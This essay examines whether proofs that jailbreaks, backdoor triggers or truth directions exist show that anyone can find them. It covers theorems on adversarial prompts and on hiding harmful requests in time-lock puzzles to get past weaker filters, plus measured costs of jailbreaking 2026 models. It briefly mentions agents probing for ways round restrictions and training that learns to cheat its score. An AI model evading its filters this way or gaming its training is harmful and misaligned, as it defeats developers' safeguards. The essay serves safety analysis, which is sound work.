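# Existence results and findability in AI safety arguments

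## Existence, search and the step to a practical conclusion

An existence claim states that at least one object with some property exists. A person can prove such a claim without knowing which object has the property or how to find it. Many arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) start from an existence claim and end in a practical conclusion, for example that a company should not release a model, or that engineers can build a lie detector. To get from the claim to the conclusion, someone or something has to search for and find a witness, meaning a specific object that proves the claim. People who make these arguments often don't say who or what would do the searching, or how much effort the search would take. Findability is whether a given searcher, with given access and a given budget, can expect to find a witness.

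Most of these arguments concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A user gives the model a text, called the prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can lead to different answers. The probabilities depend on the weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the weights and the text, so they change with every prompt. A person with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while someone with white-box access also sees the weights and activations.

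### Four arguments

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Someone might find a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a chemical weapon, or prove that one exists, and conclude that the model is unsafe to release. The dispute over the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about how strongly one jailbreak supports such a conclusion.

A related argument concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability or behaviour it has, by prompting or further training. For example, a company tests whether its model can break into computer networks, the model fails, and the company reports a low risk. A critic replies that some untried prompt would have brought the ability out, so the test is worthless.

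Researchers who look inside models make a more hopeful argument. The activations at one place in a model form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in this space along which the activations for true statements separate from those for false ones. The researchers reason that if a truth direction exists, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could read it, so engineers can build a lie detector.

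The last example is the backdoor trigger, an input condition that switches on behaviour planted in a model. Someone who tampers with the training data might teach a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. A model that behaves well in every test could still have such a trigger, so a cautious buyer concludes that no one should use the model for sensitive work.

All four conclusions may be true. None of them follows from the existence claim alone.

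### A collision that exists and that nobody can produce

Cryptography offers a case where the existence claim is certain but the alarming conclusion is false, on all public evidence. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. For SHA-256, a United States government standard, the output is 256 bits. Software uses this output as a fingerprint. For example, a digital signature usually covers a document's hash rather than the document itself. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Someone who could produce collisions at will might get a signature on a harmless contract and move it to a harmful one.

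SHA-256 must have collisions, meaning pairs of different inputs with the same hash. There are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 possible outputs, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two strings share a hash. Even if the function spread these strings evenly over the outputs, 2^256 pairs of them (about 10^77) would collide. Their number does not help anyone find one, because two random inputs match with a probability of only about one in 2^256.

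The generic way to find a collision is to hash many inputs and look for a repeated output. With q inputs there are about q²/2 pairs to compare, so 2^128 inputs give about 2^255 pairs and a roughly 39 percent chance of a collision. This is why NIST, the American standards agency, rates the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits. A machine that computed 10^21 hashes a second would take about eleven billion years to compute 2^128.

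An attacker would look for a shortcut, and cryptographers test how far shortcuts reach by attacking versions of the function with fewer than its full 64 steps. Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) report in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* that attacks had reached 24 steps by 2008 and then 31, where they stayed for more than a decade. In 2026 researchers produced an actual colliding pair for 36 steps. Porechna, Benisek and colleagues' own attack on 39 steps would take about 2^98.7 evaluations, some 660 million times fewer than the generic search. They have not run it at full scale, and they judge that the full function keeps "a substantial security margin". The argument "collisions exist, therefore signatures based on SHA-256 are worthless" therefore fails only because of the amount of computation needed to find a collision.

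The effort a search requires can fall. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed", but a more capable searcher has now found them. Two days earlier NIST (2026) had said that cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections because analytic tools were becoming more capable. Any statement about findability should therefore include the date it applies to.

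A known method may also be impractical to carry out. A separate set of papers, which Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, includes new methods for attacking two of the newer encryption standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

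### Rogaway's puzzle

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) points out that for any hash function like SHA-256, there is a short, fast program that outputs a collision because a colliding pair is already written into it. The pair exists, so the program exists, but nobody can write it down because nobody knows which pair to put in. It is therefore false to say that SHA-256 is safe because no efficient program finds a collision. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that no efficient algorithm for finding collisions is "known to man", which looks more like a remark about humanity than like mathematics. A post on a cryptography blog, *A footnote on collision-resistance*, makes the same observation about the related function SHA-512.

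Theorists have traditionally avoided this problem by defining security for a large family of functions, with a key that picks one at random. A program with a built-in collision for one key is then of little use, because the key picked will probably be different. Rogaway found this unsatisfying because NIST published SHA-1, the standard before SHA-256, as a single function rather than drawing it at random from a family, and cryptanalysts aim to break that particular function.

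Rogaway's remedy is to change the form of the theorems. In the usual, existential form, if an effective attack on some protocol exists, then an effective collision-finder exists. This is empty for a fixed function, because an effective collision-finder exists whether or not the attack does. The constructive form is still mathematics, but it is about what people are able to do. It gives an explicit recipe for turning a known effective attack on the protocol into a known effective way to find collisions. For example, suppose a signature scheme is applied to the hashes of messages, and someone can forge a signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as a message the owner did sign, the forger has found a collision. Otherwise, the forger has broken the underlying signature scheme. So if nobody can do either of those things, nobody can forge a signature.

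Much the same puzzle arises for AI, since a released model is also one fixed object. If a single jailbreak for it exists, then so does a program that prints that jailbreak in a fraction of a second. A developer therefore cannot sensibly promise that no fast attack exists, but can defend a claim that, as of some date, nobody with stated resources knows how to produce one. Similarly, a critic who shows only that a fast attack exists has shown no more than that a jailbreak exists.

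### Total search problems and constructive proof

In 1989, Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of search problems called TFNP (Total Functions in NP). A search problem belongs to TFNP if every instance has a solution and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. A solution may still be hard to find, because the definition doesn't require a quick way of finding one.

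*PPP-Completeness with Connections to Cryptography* (Sotiraki, Zampetakis and Zirdelis, 2018) uses a standard example that is close to hashing. The input is a circuit that turns n bits into n bits. The task is to find either an input whose output is all zeros or two different inputs with the same output. One of the two must exist, because if no input gives all zeros, the 2^n inputs share at most 2^n − 1 outputs and two of them collide. For n = 2, one can try all four inputs. For n = 256, the circuit may still be small enough to print, but there are 2^256 inputs, too many to try. *Hierarchies within TFNP* (2025) states, about a problem in this family, that the collision is there "regardless of whether it is efficiently computable or not".

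However, nobody has proved that any problem in TFNP is hard. Such a proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that P differs from NP. The belief that these searches are hard rests partly on links to other problems believed to be hard, and ultimately on a long record of failed attempts to solve such problems efficiently.

A constructive proof of existence also gives a method for producing a witness. The pigeonhole argument is non-constructive, as it counts strings to show that a pair exists without identifying one. This distinction is of limited use in deciding which existence proofs to worry about, because when the possibilities are finite in number and a computer can check each one, trying them all is already a method. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, studied proofs that come with a method that is too slow. A typical one relies on the fact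 that a path with one end must have another. Following the path leads to the other end, but this may take 2^n steps.

Something can also be easy to find even when the proof that it exists gives little help in finding it. A theorem of Bertrand and Chebyshev guarantees a prime number between any whole number above 1 and its double. *Hierarchies within TFNP* mentions generating large primes by a deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) as a problem that still lacks a place in the classification. In practice, software finds large primes in moments by picking numbers at random and testing them. This works because primes are easy to check and common enough, with roughly one number in 700 being prime near 2^1024. Similarly, when a theorem shows that a jailbreak must exist, we still need to know how common jailbreaks are among the inputs a searcher would actually try.

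### What to ask about the search

Four questions make the missing premise explicit: who is searching, what access and budget do they have, would they recognise a hit, and can anyone use the hit again?

Budget is the easiest to illustrate. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Jailbreaks probably exist for all four models, so knowing that they exist doesn't help a buyer or regulator decide which models to worry about. The cost estimates do help, because almost any attacker could afford $300.

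Hash collisions are trivial to recognise, because anyone can hash both strings and compare the results, and the definition of TFNP requires solutions to be easy to check. Recognition is harder in AI. A novice who asks for a weapon recipe can see that the model has not refused but may be unable to tell whether the recipe would work. An evaluator who happens to trigger a backdoor may see some insecure code and take it for an ordinary mistake. To recognise a truth direction, researchers need statements whose truth they already know, which is awkward if they want to use the detector on statements whose truth they don't know.

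*Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without modification. The first person to find that prompt had to search for it, but everyone after that could reuse it with almost no effort. A difficult search is therefore weak protection if the result is easy to share and keeps working. It is much better protection if each successful prompt works only once, for one request, and the developer can fix the vulnerability afterwards.

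The question of who searches needs a longer answer, because the possible searchers differ so much:

- Ordinary users find things by accident. None of them is trying, but there are a great many of them. A failure that turns up once in ten million conversations will turn up about a hundred times in a billion.
- Attackers search on purpose and can stop at the first hit. Their budgets run from a hobbyist's evening to the resources of a state.
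- Evaluators do red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. For attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, it puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.
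- The training process searches too, although nobody usually calls it a searcher. It changes the weights step by step towards whatever earns a better score. If there is a way to score well by cheating, training may find it without anyone having intended this, and the only hit it registers is a higher score.
- The model itself may search. An agent working on a task can try one action after another until something gets round a restriction. Models already search on behalf of people: Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that cut the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. That makes the attack about a million times cheaper, and still impractical.

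An argument can hold for one of these searchers and fail for another. Volunteers' failure to find a jailbreak in an afternoon is little evidence that a state would fail too. Someone who can read the weights may easily find a trigger that no user would ever type by accident.

### One witness against any number of failures

"No prompt makes this model do X" is a claim about every prompt, so one working prompt refutes it. No number of failed attempts proves it as long as an untried prompt might work. In principle someone could try every prompt up to a given length, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 prompts of twenty tokens. A billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

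Sampling makes the search harder still, because even a single prompt is difficult to rule out. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question on one try. If it is one in a thousand, a hundred tries with that prompt will all fail about 90 percent of the time.

A proof that no prompt works usually relies on how the system is built, since testing cannot provide one. For example, a model that can output only "yes" or "no" will not write out a recipe, whatever the prompt. Nobody has such a simple proof for a general chatbot.

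Failed searches still have value. Aumasson thought the more significant result of Anthropic's work might be a negative one. Mythos improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a very widely used cipher, but found nothing stronger and no attack on the full version. Cryptographers trust AES largely because capable people have attacked it for decades without success. That trust is about findability, and it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that no attack exists. A new kind of searcher is a good reason to look again.

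Showing that something exists and that somebody will find it supports an alarming conclusion better than a hopeful one. The argument that a model is dangerous because a jailbreak exists only requires one searcher out of many to succeed once. The argument that a lie detector is possible because a truth direction exists requires the particular people who want to build the detector to find the direction, recognise it and be able to rely on it. A truth direction is also harder to verify. One success is enough to confirm a jailbreak, but a truth direction has to separate true from false in every situation where someone will use it. Even a thousand correct verdicts don't establish that it does, and a single confident error in the wrong place is evidence against it.

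Backdoor triggers show that the difficulty of finding a witness can depend greatly on who is searching. The person who planted the trigger already knows the witness and doesn't need to search, while the defender may have to look through those 10^100 prompts without knowing what a successful one would look like.

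## Reading a proof that a jailbreak must exist

Testing cannot prove that a chatbot has no jailbreak, but some theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, one must exist. Whether these proofs show that safeguards are futile, as people often take them to, depends on the conditions and on whether they give anyone a practical way to produce a jailbreak prompt.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a much-discussed proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They assume that, for a given behaviour such as politeness, every sentence has a true score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They define a model's behaviour as the average score of the next sentence it writes. An adversarial prompt succeeds if it lowers this average to some negative level.

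### A model as two writers

Wolf and colleagues treat the model, before anyone prompts it, as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one, and they can be pictured as a bad writer and a good writer. One of them is picked at random at the start, the bad one with probability α, and writes the whole text. The reader is never told which one is writing but can guess from the text so far.

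The weight α is small in a model that has had safety training. A second number, β, measures how easy it is to tell the writers apart. Each new sentence in the bad writer's text has a probability under each writer. The logarithm of the bad writer's probability divided by the other writer's must exceed β on average, however long the text already is. With β = 1, a typical sentence by the bad writer multiplies the odds that the bad writer is at work by about 2.7. The third number, γ, measures how bad the bad writer is. It is negative, and the bad writer's average score is γ or lower whatever the prompt.

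Theorem 1 states that for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that a length of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough (the logarithms are natural ones).

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Before the prompt, the odds on the bad writer are α to 1 − α. A prompt s multiplies these odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s), so text that the bad writer is much more likely to produce than the other writer raises the odds on the bad writer. Over n sentences drawn from the bad writer, the logarithm of this ratio averages more than βn, so it must exceed βn for at least one text. Wolf and colleagues take such a text as their prompt. They then show that the model's score differs from the bad writer's by at most 2(1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s), and choose n large enough to make this bound smaller than ε.

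Suppose β = 1 and ε = 0.1. Then log 1/ε is 2.3 and log 4 is 1.4. If α is 10^-3, log 1/α is 6.9 and the total is 10.6, so 11 sentences are enough. If α is 10^-9, log 1/α is 20.7 and the total is 24.4, so the prompt needs 25 sentences. In both cases the odds end up at about 40 to 1 for the bad writer. If safety training makes the bad writer a million times rarer, the prompt needs 14 more sentences.

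The table gives the length for other values, again with ε = 0.1 and rounded up to whole sentences.

| Weight α of the bad component | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^-9 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 10^-15 | 39 | 8 | 2 |

Two extensions cover common defences. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well, the attacker's prompt must grow roughly in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

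### What carries the result

The proof depends mostly on the mixture assumption, which requires a component of the model that keeps misbehaving whatever text comes before. Wolf and colleagues correctly observe that one can write any model as a mixture, for example by the sources of its training text, but a model can misbehave occasionally without having such a component.

A model could ignore its prompt and write a rude sentence one time in a thousand, independently each time. Rudeness would then have a positive probability, but no prompt would make it more likely. If the model contained an always-rude component with positive weight α, a run of n rude sentences would have a probability of at least α. But the probability is 10^(-3n), which drops below any fixed α once n is large enough. So the model has no such component, and the theorem does not apply.

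Real models respond to their prompts, often strongly, but a model might also change course when a conversation turns nasty, or discount a suspicious passage. That would mean changing writers halfway through the text, which the mixture described above does not allow. The abstract's phrase "within the limits of this framework" is therefore a serious restriction.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related assumption in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. A model becomes more likely to continue a task when its prompt contains many examples of it, and they tested whether this likelihood rises at the rate Bayes' rule predicts. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as three non-Bayesian formulas, with average errors all between 0.160 and 0.168. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian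 formula was better than the others at predicting a whole curve from its first 5 percent.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. According to the fitted formula, this training lowered the initial weight of the unsafe behaviours but did not stop a long run of examples from bringing them back, as one would expect if training shrinks α and leaves the bad writer intact. In the small models, however, a training method that contrasts good answers with bad ones changed the components themselves, and all four formulas fitted worse after enough of this training. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian picture is compatible with how models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

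The assumption is a reasonable guess for the leading models of 2026, with some support from older and mostly smaller models. Even if it holds, the theorem covers only the model itself, and companies also put filters around their models.

### The Llama experiments and the access they needed

Building the prompt in the proof requires text drawn from the bad component, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix "is not accessible to us". In their experiments, they substituted a copy of the model that they had trained further to behave badly.

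The main experiments tested agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023. Comparing the ordinary model with its badly behaved copy gave a β of about 20. The researchers then prompted the ordinary model with text written by the copy. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank as the prompt grew, and from the slope the researchers estimated that about three sentences should be enough to turn the ordinary model's average score negative. The score did turn negative at around that length. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

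These results show that a few sentences of bad text can lead this model to write more of it. They are weaker evidence for the mixture, because the copy is a separate model, not a component of the original, and because a model that simply tends to imitate its prompt would behave in much the same way. The results are also about agreeableness, which is very different from knowledge of weapons. The theorem concerns what a model is disposed to write, and does not guarantee that the bad component has the information needed to make a nerve agent.

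A side result may matter more to developers. Before safety training, the model's β was about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, though they leave the question open. In the table, such a change, from α = 10^-3 and β = 1 to α = 10^-9 and β = 5, shortens the prompt from 11 sentences to 5.

The access requirement limits how useful the construction is to an attacker. Anyone who can retrain a model to misbehave doesn't need a jailbreak for it. The construction would help against a closed model only if text from some other badly behaved model also worked on the closed model, which the theorem does not guarantee.

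### Short prompts can be expensive to find

A second appendix shows that, under an extra condition on how much the two components' probabilities vary, most sufficiently long texts by the bad writer will work, not just one. With the measured values for Llama 2 and α = 10^-9, the length bound is five sentences, and at least 90 percent of longer texts drawn from the bad writer would bring the model's score to γ + 0.1 or lower.

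Jailbreaks are common only among texts by the bad writer. Someone who can only sample from the whole model, without a prompt, gets the bad writer with probability α, or one text in a billion if α = 10^-9.

As α falls, prompt length grows much more slowly than search time. Lowering α from 10^-3 to 10^-9 adds fourteen sentences to the guaranteed prompt when β = 1, but it makes this blind search a million times longer. Blind sampling is about the worst method anyone could choose, and FAR.AI's cost estimates show that real attackers do much better. Still, a short prompt can be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess, so a formula for length can't replace a measurement of search effort.

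### The bound is γ, not certainty

One participant in an online discussion of jailbreaks wrote that, according to the theorem, a prompt can raise the probability of any behaviour from anything above zero to arbitrarily close to 1. After rereading the paper, they withdrew the claim and marked each place where they had made it. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract describes a probability "that increases with the length of the prompt" but doesn't mention where the increase stops.

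The proof guarantees only that a prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its bad component. Suppose that component produces a sentence scored −1 in 60 percent of cases and one scored +1 in the other 40 percent. Its average score is −0.2, so γ can be −0.2. A long enough prompt is then guaranteed to bring the model's average to just above −0.2 or lower, which could still mean good behaviour two times in five. Near-certain misbehaviour follows only if γ is close to −1, which requires a component that misbehaves almost every time, whatever the prompt.

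The experiments fit this reading. Under the adversarial prompts, Llama 2 produced a mix of bad answers and answers aimed at avoiding the bad behaviour. Still, 60 percent is enough for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers often put a filter between the user and the model, usually a smaller model that reads each prompt and blocks suspicious ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a theorem about such filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

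For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there exist a model M′ and a generator of harmful prompts, about as fast as the innocent source, such that the generator's prompts can make M′ produce harmful output and no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell them from the innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to set and slow to solve. In a version that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver squares a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. The setter knows the primes and can use a shortcut. For t equal to a billion and a 2,048-bit n, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, needs a billion squarings, and extra computers don't help because each squaring starts from the result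 of the last. The proof hides the harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt, using a puzzle that M′ has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

This result is stronger than the theorem about mixtures in one respect, because its proof gives a fast method for producing the prompts. Anyone can use the method without retraining a model or sharing a secret with it. The proof is therefore constructive in the sense used earlier, and finding a prompt takes almost no search.

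The result concerns only M′, a model built for the proof. M′ looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves it and obeys what it finds. An ordinary model given the same prompt would answer only the innocent text. Ball and colleagues conceded in the 2025 version that M′ "may exhibit contrived behavior". In the later version, they reply that an outside body imposing a filter without seeing the model's weights needs one that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims a guarantee for all models, but it does not show that a particular filter fails on a particular model.

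"Significantly faster" usually refers to a gap between t steps and t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1 (a different ε from the one above). If ε were one half and the puzzle took 10^12 steps, the theorem would rule out filters limited to about a million steps. It would not rule out a filter that used a tenth of the model's computing power.

Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of them and ShieldGemma 79 percent. When the researchers disguised the prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 66 to 88 percent, depending on the disguise. These results are good evidence that the filters were weak, but they support the theorem less, because Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it was guarding.

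The theorem does not cover a filter with about as much computing power as the model, or one that can read the model's weights and activations. Ball and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and they recommend that government auditors get access to the weights. The theorem does not apply to a model that refuses harmful requests on its own, because M′ passes the hidden request to an underlying model that is assumed to comply. It also does not cover banning abusive accounts or repairing holes after they are discovered.

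A separate theorem covers filters on the model's output, and it holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. But it concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly, such as the long-term effect of a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise. A filter that looks for a weapon recipe in plain language is much closer to that easy case.

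A further result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It applies only to kinds of rewriting that some hidden watermark could survive, and no known watermark survives every kind.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* brought this work to a wide audience. The article is more careful than its headline when it ties the result to safety systems that use fewer resources than the model, but it then concludes that the results should hold "for any filter-based alignment system, and for any future technologies". The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it shows only that no filter much weaker than the model has a guarantee covering every model. A working prompt is better evidence that a given product has a hole. The article describes how a team led by Jaiden Fairoze got disguised requests past the filters on Gemini,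 DeepSeek and Grok in October 2025, which shows that those products had holes at the time.

### A robust classifier that exists and that nobody can compute

Hopeful existence claims run into the same difficulty. Researchers have known since about 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a wrong answer. They call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and a classifier that resists them is robust. People seem to classify images fairly robustly, which suggests that robust classifiers can exist. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why nobody had managed to build one.

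"Adversarial examples from computational constraints" lists four possible explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. Its results count against the second explanation and show that the third is possible.

They prove that if a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of training examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. With 2^100 candidates, that number is proportional to 100. However, the method that achieves this compares all the candidates, and no computer could finish comparing 2^100 (about 10^30) of them, even though the training examples would fit on a laptop.

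Bubeck and colleagues construct a task for which no method in a large class offers an efficient alternative to comparing every candidate classifier. An ordinary classifier for the task is easy to learn. A classifier that is robust even to large input changes exists, and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. But for these methods, learning one that withstands even small changes takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of input features.

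This last result covers only methods that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. Most standard methods work like that, including the usual way of training neural networks, but some do not. The task is also artificial. Bubeck and colleagues have shown that a robust classifier can exist but be infeasible to find, and they do not claim to have shown that this is why classifiers fail on real images.

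Sometimes the difficulty is in running a robust classifier rather than finding one. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to use, although fast non-robust ones exist.

Computational hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which adversarial examples exist for a large share of inputs, but an attacker with limited computing power can find them for only a small share. SHA-256 is similar in that collisions must exist but nobody knows how to find one. Nobody has yet built a chatbot whose jailbreaks are provably hard to find in this sense.

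### A checklist for theorems of this kind

- Is the theorem about every model or about some model? The filter theorem concerns a model built for the proof, so a developer can accept it and still argue that a filter works on the developer's own model.
- Has anyone tested the assumptions on the model in dispute? For the mixture assumption, the evidence comes from Llama and Gemma models and is indirect.
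- How much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions? *Mission Impossible* (2024) contains a theorem headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable". One of its inputs is how far an attacker's wording can shift the model's output, which is a large part of what a tester would want to find out.
- What counts as success? In *Mission Impossible*, a prompt counts as a jailbreak if harmful answers have a probability above some small threshold p, and the attacker may need about 1/p calls to see one. With p at one in a million, a "jailbroken" model would refuse almost every time. In the mixture theorem, success is a low average score for a single sentence.
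- Who could produce the prompt, with what access and at what cost? If the proof gives no method, or a method that needs the model's weights, it tells a company little about the risk from ordinary users.
- Do the quantities fit a real system? *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that if one adversarial prompt exists, infinitely many do, because one can always add harmless text to a prompt that works. Real models accept prompts only up to a fixed length, so the true number is finite. In any case, a larger number of padded copies doesn't make the first one easier to find.
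- Which defence would break one of the conditions? A limit on prompt length may do it for the mixture theorem, and access to the model's activations does it for the filter theorem. This is often the most useful thing to take from such a proof, since it tells engineers where to look.
- Would the theorem apply equally to weak and strong systems? If so, it cannot help anyone choose between them.

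## Measuring what a jailbreak costs to find

A proof that a jailbreak exists does not show how hard it is to find, and some developers now defend their models by arguing about that difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning. (A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests.) OpenAI says it aims for attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover one. This is a claim about findability, which people can test by searching for universal jailbreaks and recording the time and effort they spend.

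### Results for the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, contains such a record. Trajectory Labs, an Anthropic contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to help reproduce exploits (working attacks) for publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic judged one to be permitted work, and six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could have turned into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions.

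Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it has put countermeasures in place. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000 for running only the model under attack, not the models attacking it.

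The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has had more success. In spring 2026 its experts broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Today identifies the model as GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak was universal and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

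Claude Fable 5 followed in June. SC Media reported that the institute got a jailbreak to work on single exchanges within a few hours and on multi-step tasks after about two days, but did not get the model through a complete long task. The institute cautioned against comparing these times. Outsiders had earlier spent more than 1,000 hours on the same model in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, and according to SecurityWeek they found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because a jailbreak can work without being universal. Still, one group of searchers may achieve less in 1,000 hours than another does in two days.

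The institute apparently did not get to test the next version before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The September figures for Claude therefore come from Anthropic and from testers it worked with. Most of these figures also come from failed attempts to find a jailbreak, which give at best a rough lower limit on the effort required.

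### What each unit leaves out

AISI reports its results in hours of expert work. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, calls this a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. It leaves out the expert's years of practice, the techniques left over from earlier tests and the computing that ran in the meantime. The firms that tested GPT-6 Astra could also see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer.

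A single search time is also a noisy measurement. If successes come at random at a steady average rate and one search took seven hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average search time runs from about 2 to 277 hours. Under the same assumption, the times of two single searches must differ by a factor of 39 before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Real searches are less random, because experts learn as they go and try their best ideas first. Even so, one search per model can reliably detect only large differences.

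A count of queries is closer to what the developer sees, since every query to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. OpenAI reports some of its tests this way: for a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figure of 1.4 percent for one attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra would imply about a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. In practice they are not independent, because good attackers learn from each failure and poor ones repeat the same mistake. The count also omits any preparation the attacker does on other models, where the developer can't see it.

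Estimating the cost in money puts labour, queries and computing on one scale, as in FAR.AI's estimate of under $300 for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the total depends on the wage assumed, and a hobbyist may count their own time as free. A price also suggests that the skill is for sale, but a criminal group with $10,000 may not know anyone who could do the work, or may not trust the people who offer.

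### The spread between models, topics and providers

The widest comparison so far is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have. The effort needed to find the jailbreaks varied greatly, as the following figures from the report and Davies's talk show.

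| What differs | Harder to jailbreak | Easier to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | newer system, over 7 hours | older system, 10 minutes |
| Topic: one model | biological misuse, about 5 hours | other harmful topics, about 10 minutes |
| Provider: recent models from different companies | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

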